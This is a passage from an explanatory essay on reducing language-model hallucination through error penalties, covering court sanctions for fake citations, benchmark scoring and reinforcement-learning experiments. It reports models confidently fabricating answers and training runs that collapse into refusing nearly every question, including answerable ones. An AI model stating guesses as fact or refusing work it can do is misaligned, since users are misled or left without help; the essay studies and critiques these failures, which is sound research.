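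Courts also treat people more leniently when they admit their errors. *Fivehouse* cites a public defender in the same district who reported the invented cases in her own filing, and the court let her file a corrected version. This leniency partly offsets the reward for hiding errors. A training scheme could copy it by penalising an error less if the model later reports it than if a grader catches it, provided that the reduction doesn't make it worthwhile to fabricate first and confess afterwards.

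### When the rule doesn't ask

Some court rules apply regardless of intent. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge John K. Bush (2026) applied both a rule that depends on intent and one that doesn't to the same briefs. Two lawyers had filed more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. The court left typos and sloppy citations out of that count because ordinary carelessness could explain them. Rule 38, on frivolous appeals, doesn't require intent, so the court could order the lawyers to pay their opponents' costs whatever they had intended.

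The court could punish the two lawyers further only under its inherent authority, which requires bad faith. It found bad faith partly because any reasonable lawyer should know that a case supported only by made-up law has no merit, and partly because the two had refused to explain themselves. Each had to pay $15,000 on top of fees and double costs, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*.

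Another appeals court sanctioned a lawyer under Rule 38 who had cited seven cases that ChatGPT invented. She said she had never intended to misrepresent the law. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that her intention wasn't decisive, because courts judge conduct objectively under the rule.

Being right doesn't excuse a fake citation, and two courts have in effect penalised lucky guesses. The legal arguments in the *Fivehouse* brief were valid, but the court still punished the invented quotations. Bush quotes a 2025 decision from Alabama, *United States v. McGee*, which rejects the idea that genuine authority for a point makes up for the harm done by fake citations.

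Sanctions haven't stopped court filings that contain AI-invented material. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about such material held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill. The use of AI grew over the same period, so these figures can't show what would have happened without sanctions. Deterrence should also work better in training than in court, because a training program can score every answer the model gives, while a lawyer may hope that nobody checks the citations.

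Negative marking in exams goes further than Rule 38 and takes no account at all of the candidate's state of mind. Until 2016, the American SAT deducted a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with five options, just enough to cancel the average gain from blind guessing. A candidate who misremembered a fact lost the same quarter mark as one who guessed wrong.

The equal penalty still affects the two candidates differently. The one who misremembered expects to be right and answers despite the penalty. The one with no idea can see that a guess gains nothing on average, and would do better to leave the question blank if the penalty were slightly larger. Each candidate decides using a private estimate of being right. The examiner never needs to know that estimate, and candidates gain nothing by hiding it, because looking more confident doesn't change the mark.

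Deducting marks for wrong answers penalises honest errors, and a lucky guess still earns full marks. If the penalty is too high, candidates stop answering questions they would probably have got right. The method also depends on candidates judging how likely they are to be right, so it does little to stop someone who is confidently wrong about everything.

Developers of language models can judge each wrong answer by its cause, as research investigators do, or use a scoring rule that gives guessing no expected benefit, as examiners do. The first approach requires evidence of the model's knowledge and confidence that remains reliable once training depends on it. The second doesn't require detecting guesses, but it works only as well as the model can estimate its own chance of being right.

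## One fixed penalty for every wrong answer

Simple algebra extends the SAT's quarter-mark deduction to any other question, including the open questions people ask chatbots. The algebra is the same whether the points are marks on a test or rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ points. (The Greek letter lambda stands for the error penalty.) Let p be the model's probability of being right. A model that answers gains 1 point with probability p and loses λ points with probability 1 − p, so on average it scores

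p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining scores 0. Answering is therefore the better choice whenever (1 + λ)p is greater than λ, which means whenever p is above the answering threshold

t = λ/(1 + λ)

C. K. Chow worked out this kind of rule in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could classify an input or reject it as too uncertain. Kalai and colleagues cite Chow's paper as the classic treatment of error penalties.

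Only the relative sizes of the gaps between the three scores affect when the candidate should answer. An examiner could instead give 1 for a right answer, t for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. An answer then earns p on average and a blank earns t, so the candidate should again answer when p is above t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns them back into 1, 0 and −λ.

| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold t | Average score if p = 0.95 | Average score if p = 0.0001 |
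|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| 0.25 (the old SAT) | 0.20 | 0.94 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −3.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −9.00 |

With λ = 3, a model that is 95% likely to be right averages 0.80 points by answering, so it should answer. Scott Alexander's "John Smith" guess, with p = 0.0001, loses almost 3 points on average, so the model should leave that question blank. Either answer loses 3 points if it is wrong, but the average deduction is 0.15 points for the well-founded answer and almost 3 for the guess, about 20 times as much. A flat penalty therefore already falls more heavily on guesses than on honest errors, without anyone having to tell them apart.

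The well-informed model still loses an average of 15 points per 100 such answers because of honest errors, but this doesn't change what it should do unless λ is above 19, which puts the threshold above 0.95.

The choice of λ also sets the probability below which an answer counts as a guess. An answer with a 30% chance of being right is worth giving in a pub quiz if the penalty is below about 0.43. For questions about drug doses, a penalty of 9 would discourage any answer with less than a 90% chance of being right.

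### When the model misjudges its chances

The rule works only if the model can estimate p when it decides whether to answer, and if that estimate falls on the correct side of t.

A rough estimate of p is often enough. The average score from answering is (1 + λ)(p − t), so a bad decision loses more points the further p is from the threshold t. With λ = 3, answering at p = 0.70 loses only 0.2 points on average. A model could overestimate its chance of being right with "John Smith" a thousandfold, putting it at 10%, and still correctly leave the question blank.

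Systematic overconfidence does more damage. If a model thinks it is 90% likely to be right but is right only 60% of the time, it will answer when λ = 3 and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. An underconfident model that thinks it is 60% likely to be right but is right 90% of the time will abstain and miss out on an average of 0.6 points per question.

A firmly held misconception is worse still. A model that is 95% sure the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will incur the penalty every time someone asks. Raising λ won't make it abstain until the threshold passes 95%, and by then it should also decline many questions it would have got right.

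### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so λ and the threshold are both zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the question. The number of plausible answers is finite and at least one must be right, so at least one has a chance above zero of being right. Giving that answer earns more than zero on average, while abstaining earns zero.

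The proof assumes that the grader will accept some answer other than an abstention. A few tests don't meet this assumption. One question in a benchmark for social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The answer marked correct is that nobody can tell.

Such tests rarely decide how a model ranks, though. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Only WildBench, which uses real conversations with users, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations, so a plausible fabrication could score higher than an honest "I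 don't know".

Another of the ten, *Humanity's Last Exam*, also records each model's stated confidence and reports its calibration. Kalai and colleagues don't accept this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that invented every answer and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, yet users who ignored the confidence figures would receive only inventions.

Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and finished models. A technique that stops a model from making things up usually also prevents a few lucky guesses, so the model's accuracy falls and the technique seems to have made it worse. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more specialised hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks still penalise abstention.

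Leaderboards have changed a little since that survey. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an overall index of nine tests. One of them, AA-Omniscience, makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding wrong answers. The index also includes a revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam*, in which models must still give a confidence figure but only right answers count towards the score.

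### Stating the penalty in the question

Another problem is that a model that doesn't know the penalty can follow its guidelines and still score badly. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, which fits any penalty above zero. A cautious model that answers only when it is 90% sure follows that ranking, but it will lose points on a test with λ = 1 because it declines questions that it should attempt. A bolder model that answers whenever it is at least 50% sure also follows the ranking, but it will do badly on a test with λ = 9.

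Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. With λ = 1, the instructions would tell the model that a correct answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, and that it should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 0, they would tell it to make its best guess. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding such instructions to existing benchmarks, so that admitting ignorance no longer conflicts with scoring well on the tests developers already care about.

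They tested the idea on all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, people wrote these questions after browsing the web, and each has a single answer that doesn't change over time. Most of the questions also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate.

The experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered with and without a consistency check, in which it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it submitted the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. When the instructions said that errors carried no penalty, abstaining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead.

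In this table, each cell gives the average score per question without the check, followed by the score with it:

| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
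| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers all four models' scores for ordinary accuracy, in the first column, by 3 to 13 points out of 100. A developer who cared only about accuracy would leave the check out. It improves the scores in every other column.

The gains at λ = 0 with the penalty stated are weaker evidence than they seem, because there the check only chooses between two answers and never abstains. The check also helps all four models at λ = 1 when the penalty isn't stated, so abstention is worthwhile mostly because of the penalty itself.

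Stating the penalty improves scores even without the check. At λ = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.07 to 0.14 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.43 to 0.46. Claude also gained 9 points at λ = 0, because it had been declining about a third of the questions and some of the guesses it made instead were right.

Subtracting the second column of scores from the first gives each model's error rate. Per 100 questions, the check removed about 7 of GPT-5's right answers and about 30 of its wrong ones, so it is worthwhile at any penalty above roughly 0.23. For Gemini, it removed 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones, so the penalty has to be above about 0.53 for the check to be worthwhile.

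### Scores below zero

Kalai and colleagues also set the penalty at 3 and 9 and stated it in the question. Without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at both levels, so each would have done better declining every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered far too often.

The answers that the models gave without knowing the penalty show how large the losses can be. Those answers don't depend on λ, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them for each penalty, as they explain in the notes to their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*. (The notes list GPT-5.2 where the paper has GPT-5.) The error rates from the first table give these approximate scores, again without and with the check:

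| Model | λ = 3, not stated | λ = 9, not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

A model scores above zero only if the fraction of its answers that are right is above t, which is 75% at λ = 3. Gemini was right on about 72% of the questions it answered, and the other three were right on 51% to 55%.

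When the penalty is stated, a calibrated model that follows the instructions abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold, so its score can't average below zero, even on a benchmark as hard as SimpleQA. Harder questions only bring its score closer to zero. A clearly negative score means that the model overestimated its chances of being right or didn't abstain when they were too low. Kalai and colleagues read these results as strong overconfidence.

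Models aren't blind to their chances, though. Kalai and colleagues also reran the comparison between o4-mini and one of its more careful successors, GPT-5-mini:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instructions about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instructions about scoring | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
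| o4-mini, told that errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When GPT-5-mini was told there was no penalty for guessing, it answered nearly everything and overtook o4-mini on accuracy. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it could abstain and had no instructions. It had therefore been declining mostly the right questions, which means it had some access to p, the probability that its answer was right. But 43% is well below the 75% needed to justify answering under a penalty of 3, so it was answering far too often for high stakes.

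### When nobody states the stakes

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with no stated penalty are closer to real use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Someone who asks how much weight a lift can carry doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. The model has to infer that an error here matters more than a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for. It may also need to treat overstating the lift's limit as worse than understating it, a difference that a single λ for all wrong answers can't represent.

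A model could follow every stated penalty perfectly and still choose a poor threshold when it isn't given one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties, set to suit each question, could measure how well a model chooses its own threshold, although it would be difficult to agree on how harmful each error is. Developers can partly address this problem by putting a default threshold in the standing instructions for a particular product, such as an assistant for pharmacists.

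Their scoring also sorts every reply into right, wrong or abstained, so it has no suitable category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 15 June". They chose this simple scheme deliberately and would like later tests to give credit for hedging.

### How current models do when errors cost points

The simplest penalty in use is λ = 1, which takes off a point for every wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found this "net score" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report Anthropic published on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's SimpleQA results give net scores of −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and −51 for o4-mini.

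AA-Omniscience uses the same penalty on questions from 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no search or other tools. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Artificial Analysis calculates two figures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

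The net score runs from −100 to 100. A partially correct answer, such as "25" when the answer is 24.8, neither gains nor loses a point. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right.

The model's instructions rank admitting ignorance above giving a wrong answer but don't specify by how much, so the model has to guess how confident it should be before answering. With λ = 1, the best threshold is 50%. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure gives up an average of 0.6 points on every question it has an 80% chance of getting right.

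When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 36%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, giving it a net score of about −10.

Scores have risen a lot since then. By April 2026 the highest accuracy on the original test was 57%, for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis. In October the company released a new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the new version with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so easier questions can't explain the improvement.

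By subtraction, Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it doesn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which is probably a very small model judging by its name, is next at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

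The hallucination rate can also penalise a model for answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines the other 9. If it then correctly answers one of those 9, it still makes 12 errors, but out of 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21, so its hallucination rate rises from 57% to 60%. In Artificial Analysis' overall index, it would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so the extra right answer would slightly lower its score. The net score doesn't have this fault, because a right answer always adds a point.

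The ranking of models also depends on the penalty. Raising λ from 1 to 3 would lower Claude Fable 5.2's score from 67 to 43 for the same answers. A more cautious model with 60% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would fall only from 58 to 55, and take the lead. With λ = 9, Claude would score about −29. It might well abstain more if told the penalty, which is a good reason to state it.

Artificial Analysis has considered a lighter penalty, because a model that refuses everything shouldn't rank so high. With λ = 0.5, a model that answers every question and gets half of them right would score 25 instead of 0. It would also lower the threshold for answering to a one-in-three chance of being right, which would encourage answers that are more likely to be wrong than right.

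### The same score for different errors

The net score counts every wrong answer the same, whatever the reason for the error. Two calibrated models could each get 79 of 100 questions right, get 12 wrong and decline nine, for a score of 67. The first gives 91 answers, each with about an 87% chance of being right, so its 12 errors are all honest errors. The second is certain of 78 answers and makes 13 wild guesses, one of which happens to be right, so its 12 errors are all guesses.

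The first can't raise its score by abstaining, because each of its answers gains more than it loses on average. The second would gain 11 points, for a score of 78, if it declined the 13 questions on which it guessed. Someone who saw only the totals couldn't tell that the second had lost points by guessing.

Some of the errors in the total are far from fabrications. In one example from the grading instructions that Artificial Analysis published with the original test, the correct answer is a version number of the programming library NumPy, "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect. In another, the model names the wrong Arkansas county as the location of the farm at issue in a 1963 court case. The model loses a full point for each answer.

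The grader does distinguish a labelled guess from an answer stated as fact. If a model says it doesn't know and then offers a possible answer, the reply counts as not attempted. One example asks who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model says it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply earns no points. It would also have lost none if both names had been wrong, whereas a wrong name stated as fact would have lost a point.

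Testing models under several stated penalties in turn would reveal more than any single net score. At λ = 3, the model with 91 fairly sure answers should keep them all, while the one with 13 wild guesses should drop those 13. If an error disappears as the stated penalty rises, the model had enough information to avoid it. The remaining errors are harder to interpret because they may be honest errors or badly overconfident guesses.

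## Training models to abstain

Developers can also use the error penalty directly in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. As in a test, nobody has to detect which answers were guesses.

In theory, the best policy under this reward is to answer whenever the probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). But training adjusts the model in thousands of small steps, each based on a handful of sampled answers, instead of calculating this policy directly. The result is sometimes a model that refuses everything.

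### Comparing answers in a group

Most of the experiments on abstention use some version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. It handles each training question in five steps:

1. The model writes several answers, often eight, with random sampling so that they differ.
2. The grader gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
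4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The final figure is called the answer's advantage.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Larger advantages cause larger changes.

Suppose λ is 1 and the eight attempts at a hard question include two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.25, so abstaining did better than average. Its advantage is 0.30, and the model becomes slightly more likely to abstain on questions like this. On an easier question, the model might give five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions. The average reward is then 0.5. Abstaining has an advantage of −0.71, so training discourages it.

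The same reward of zero therefore encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, although the program never measures the model's confidence. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Rewards of +1, 0 and −1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried the simplest version, with a penalty of 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents.

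They compared this reward with a binary one that gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Under the binary reward, the model learns nothing from a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, because both get −1. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention scores higher. In training, the binary reward quickly reduced abstention to almost zero.

These are the results for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents.

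| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 5.3 |
| Imitating correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 1.4 |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 15.2 |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 18.9 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 20.8 |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 |

R-Tuning also trains by imitation, but the example answer to a hard question is "I don't know". Hard questions here were those Llama had got wrong in all 256 attempts. RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to refuse questions they can't answer.

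TruthRL produced about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the binary reward, and 20 fewer wrong ones. The trade-off was also good when the models had no documents and had to rely on memory. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen gave 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions after training than before, and 48 fewer wrong ones. Llama gave 1 fewer right answer and 33 fewer wrong ones.

Wei and colleagues also picked out CRAG questions that almost none of the methods could answer. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong, whereas the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. Most of the errors that TruthRL avoided on these questions were probably guesses.

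Training may not have made the model better at recognising its guesses. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the TruthRL training on three models and three sets of factual questions. They compared each trained model with its original version plus a filter, which withheld the answers that changed most when the model tried again (those with the highest semantic entropy). They set the filter so that both answered the same share of questions.

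Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84% wrong. The filter did about as well, at 85%. TruthRL still made fewer errors overall, because it had become better at answering the remaining questions.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models for accuracy alone and added a filter that estimated from a model's internal activity whether each answer was right. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this combination's error rate averaged about 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The original models already contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and TruthRL mostly trained them to abstain in those cases.

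### Changing the reward for "I don't know"

Developers can also keep the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining. Answering then gives an average reward of 2p − 1, where p is the probability of being right. This is higher than an abstention reward of r when p is above (1 + r)/2.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tried four values of r on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026). They added "I don't know" to the four original options and trained two small models, IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B.

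| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering threshold | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite went from hardly ever abstaining to always abstaining when the reward rose from −0.25 to 0.3. Its average accuracy helps explain the change, because Granite had got 47% of the questions right before training, without the "I don't know" option, and its abstentions jumped when the threshold passed that figure. Qwen had got 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, and it kept answering most questions. Granite seems to have come close to making a single choice, to answer or to abstain, for all the questions.

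The model was somewhat selective about which questions it answered. When the reward for abstaining was 0, it answered about a fifth of them, getting 15% of all questions right and 6% wrong. With a reward of 0.3, those same answers would have earned slightly more than complete refusal, so refusing every question doesn't appear to be the best policy even at that reward. The difference is small, though, and the test had only about 100 questions.

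By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that varying the abstention reward in TruthRL usually had little effect on how often models answered. Increasing the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 raises the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%, but the share of questions answered changed by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. On TriviaQA, for instance, Qwen2.5 answered 74% of questions at the lowest reward and 73% at the highest. The same adjustment can therefore have a large effect on one model and almost none on another.

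Training can also fail to produce any abstentions. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" only about 0.03% of the time before training, so groups of eight attempts almost never included an abstention to reward. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it still never abstained. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples in which 30% of the answers, chosen at random, were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, that version abstained on 39% of the problems. Its accuracy was 35%, compared with 46% for the original model with the option to abstain.

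### How training can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues explained the jump to complete refusal mathematically in *Abstention as an Action* (August 2026). They showed that penalising errors can push a model towards refusing every question, including ones it would almost certainly get right.

Their experiments used a mixture of questions. About 80% were hard ones that the model got right 15–35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones that it got right at least 90% of the time. The penalty was 4.5, which puts the answering threshold at 82%. If the model is right on 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones, three policies earn these average rewards:

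| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

Refusing every question closes most of the gap in average reward between the worst policy and the best. During training, the average reward would climb steeply and level off near zero. A developer could mistake this for success, because the curve gives little sign that the model has stopped answering questions it could get right.

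The model ends up there because the same internal numbers affect whether it answers each question, so an adjustment that makes it less likely to answer a hard question also makes it less likely to answer an easy one. In total, the hard questions in this mixture push the model towards refusing about 17 times as strongly as the easy ones push it towards answering.

Easy questions could in principle teach a model to answer again after it has learned to refuse hard ones, but the model can only learn that an answer earns a reward by giving it. If P is the probability that the model answers, the training signal on that choice is proportional to P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.001 when P is 0.1%. At 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight responses consist entirely of abstentions, all with a reward of zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

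Developers often add a separate penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving too far from the original model. Since the original model answered most questions, this penalty should pull the trained model back towards answering. Che and colleagues prove that this pull contains the same factor, P(1 − P), as the reward signal, so the two fade together.

The collapse requires three conditions, and in their analysis removing any one of them prevents it:

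- Answering every question loses points on average, because the model's average accuracy is below the answering threshold.
- The decisions about different questions depend on shared internal numbers, through a signal that can vary only within limits.
- Abstaining is a choice that the model makes during training, not a rule that someone applies to its answers later.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5 1.5B with questions from two factual benchmarks. They set aside 500 easy questions and measured how likely the model was to answer each. In all three runs, the median probability fell from 100% to below 1% after ten training steps. The model hadn't lost the knowledge, since it still got 94–97% right when the researchers made it answer anyway.

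In a second set of runs, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had caused the collapse.

A larger, 7-billion-parameter version of the model also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps and then recovered, so the collapse isn't always permanent. However, that was a single run, and the smaller model showed no sign of recovery after 8,000 steps.

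The researchers chose the mixture of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first token. They didn't test refusals in the model's own words. But answering everything can easily lose points even when nobody has chosen the questions for that purpose. Most models scored below zero on AA-Omniscience when it launched, and Che and colleagues infer that training them on such questions with a penalty of 1 would at first push them towards refusal, assuming that each refuses when its confidence is below a sharp cut-off.

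TruthRL used a penalty of 1 and didn't collapse into always abstaining. Che and colleagues suggest that its training questions were easy enough to prevent this, especially with documents to consult. That may not explain all of TruthRL's results. Without documents, the Qwen model trained with the binary reward answered nearly every CRAG question and got only 35% right, so answering everything would have lost points. The TruthRL version still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. Low average accuracy therefore makes a collapse possible but evidently not certain.

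Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, looked for the penalty at which a model stops answering. Their version of Qwen2.5 1.5B got 70% of grade-school mathematics problems right, which equals the answering threshold when the penalty is about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model stopped answering in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the only run, although its initial accuracy was slightly below the threshold.

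They explain this as a race between two effects of training, which makes the model answer less often but more accurately. If accuracy passes the threshold while the model is still answering often enough to learn, the model recovers. They didn't isolate this effect in the mathematics experiment, but they did with logic puzzles, where a model could take a guaranteed reward or attempt an answer that a program would check. In nine pairs of runs that started below the threshold, they rewarded correct attempts in one run and rewarded attempts at random, with the same initial average, in the other. Five of the runs that rewarded correct attempts survived and two were undecided, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

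This suggests starting with a low penalty and raising it once the model's accuracy is high enough. On the harder logic puzzles, models that started under a more generous reward kept attempting at least 67% of them after the reward became less generous. Models trained under the less generous reward from the start fell to attempting 4–15%. Bottman and Oblomkov haven't tried this schedule with "I don't know".

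*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes another fix, which lowers the reward for abstaining when a model refuses too often and raises it when the model refuses too rarely. Che and colleagues would instead train the model to always answer and report its confidence, and apply a confidence threshold only after training.

### What dividing by the spread removes

Another problem is that the fourth step of GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation, can erase the difference between a mild penalty and a harsh one. Che and colleagues left this step out of their experiments on complete models, so it didn't cause the collapse there.

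For example, suppose a group of eight answers contains four wrong answers and four abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1 and 0, their average is −0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5. The advantages are therefore −1 for the wrong answers and +1 for the abstentions. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the advantages are still −1 and +1. The gap between the rewards is nine times as large, but so is the standard deviation, and dividing by it cancels the increase.

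In general, if a fraction ρ of the group gets the higher reward, the advantages are √((1 − ρ)/ρ) for those answers and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the rest. The size of the rewards has disappeared from both formulas. The penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions:

| Eight answers | Advantages with λ = 1 | Advantages with λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wrong, 4 abstentions | wrong −1, abstain +1 | wrong −1, abstain +1 |
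| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | wrong −2.65, abstain +0.38 | wrong −2.65, abstain +0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 abstentions | right +2.65, abstain −0.38 | right +2.65, abstain −0.38 |
| 3 right, 3 wrong, 2 abstentions | right +1.15, wrong −1.15, abstain 0 | right +0.86, wrong −1.29, abstain +0.64 |

The two middle rows describe a model that rarely answers. A single right answer has an advantage of +2.65 and a single wrong one −2.65, whatever penalty the developer chose. Che and colleagues conclude that the effective penalty is then always 1 and the effective threshold 50%. With a stated penalty of 9, an answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 3 points on average. The penalty is meant to stop such guesses, but training would still push the model towards making them.

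This may also explain why the abstention reward made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. That reward, too, has no effect in a group with only two different rewards, as long as it stays between −1 and 1. Jha and colleagues don't report how many groups had all three outcomes, but their small models, answering multiple-choice questions, may have produced more of them.

### Following a stated target

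The loss of signal matters most when one model has to follow many different penalties, because training a separate model for each would be impractical. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. This suggests varying the stated penalty during training so that the model learns to respond to it.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics problems with GRPO. For each problem, they drew a threshold at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty for errors to match. The model's refusals barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even when errors carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attributed this failure to the difficulty of learning so many policies at once, and switched to training the model to state its confidence.

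He, He and colleagues gave a different explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (October 2026). They repeated the failed method and counted the different rewards in each group. Groups with three different rewards were rare and became rarer during training, so the division removed the effect of the stated threshold from nearly all groups. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't help.

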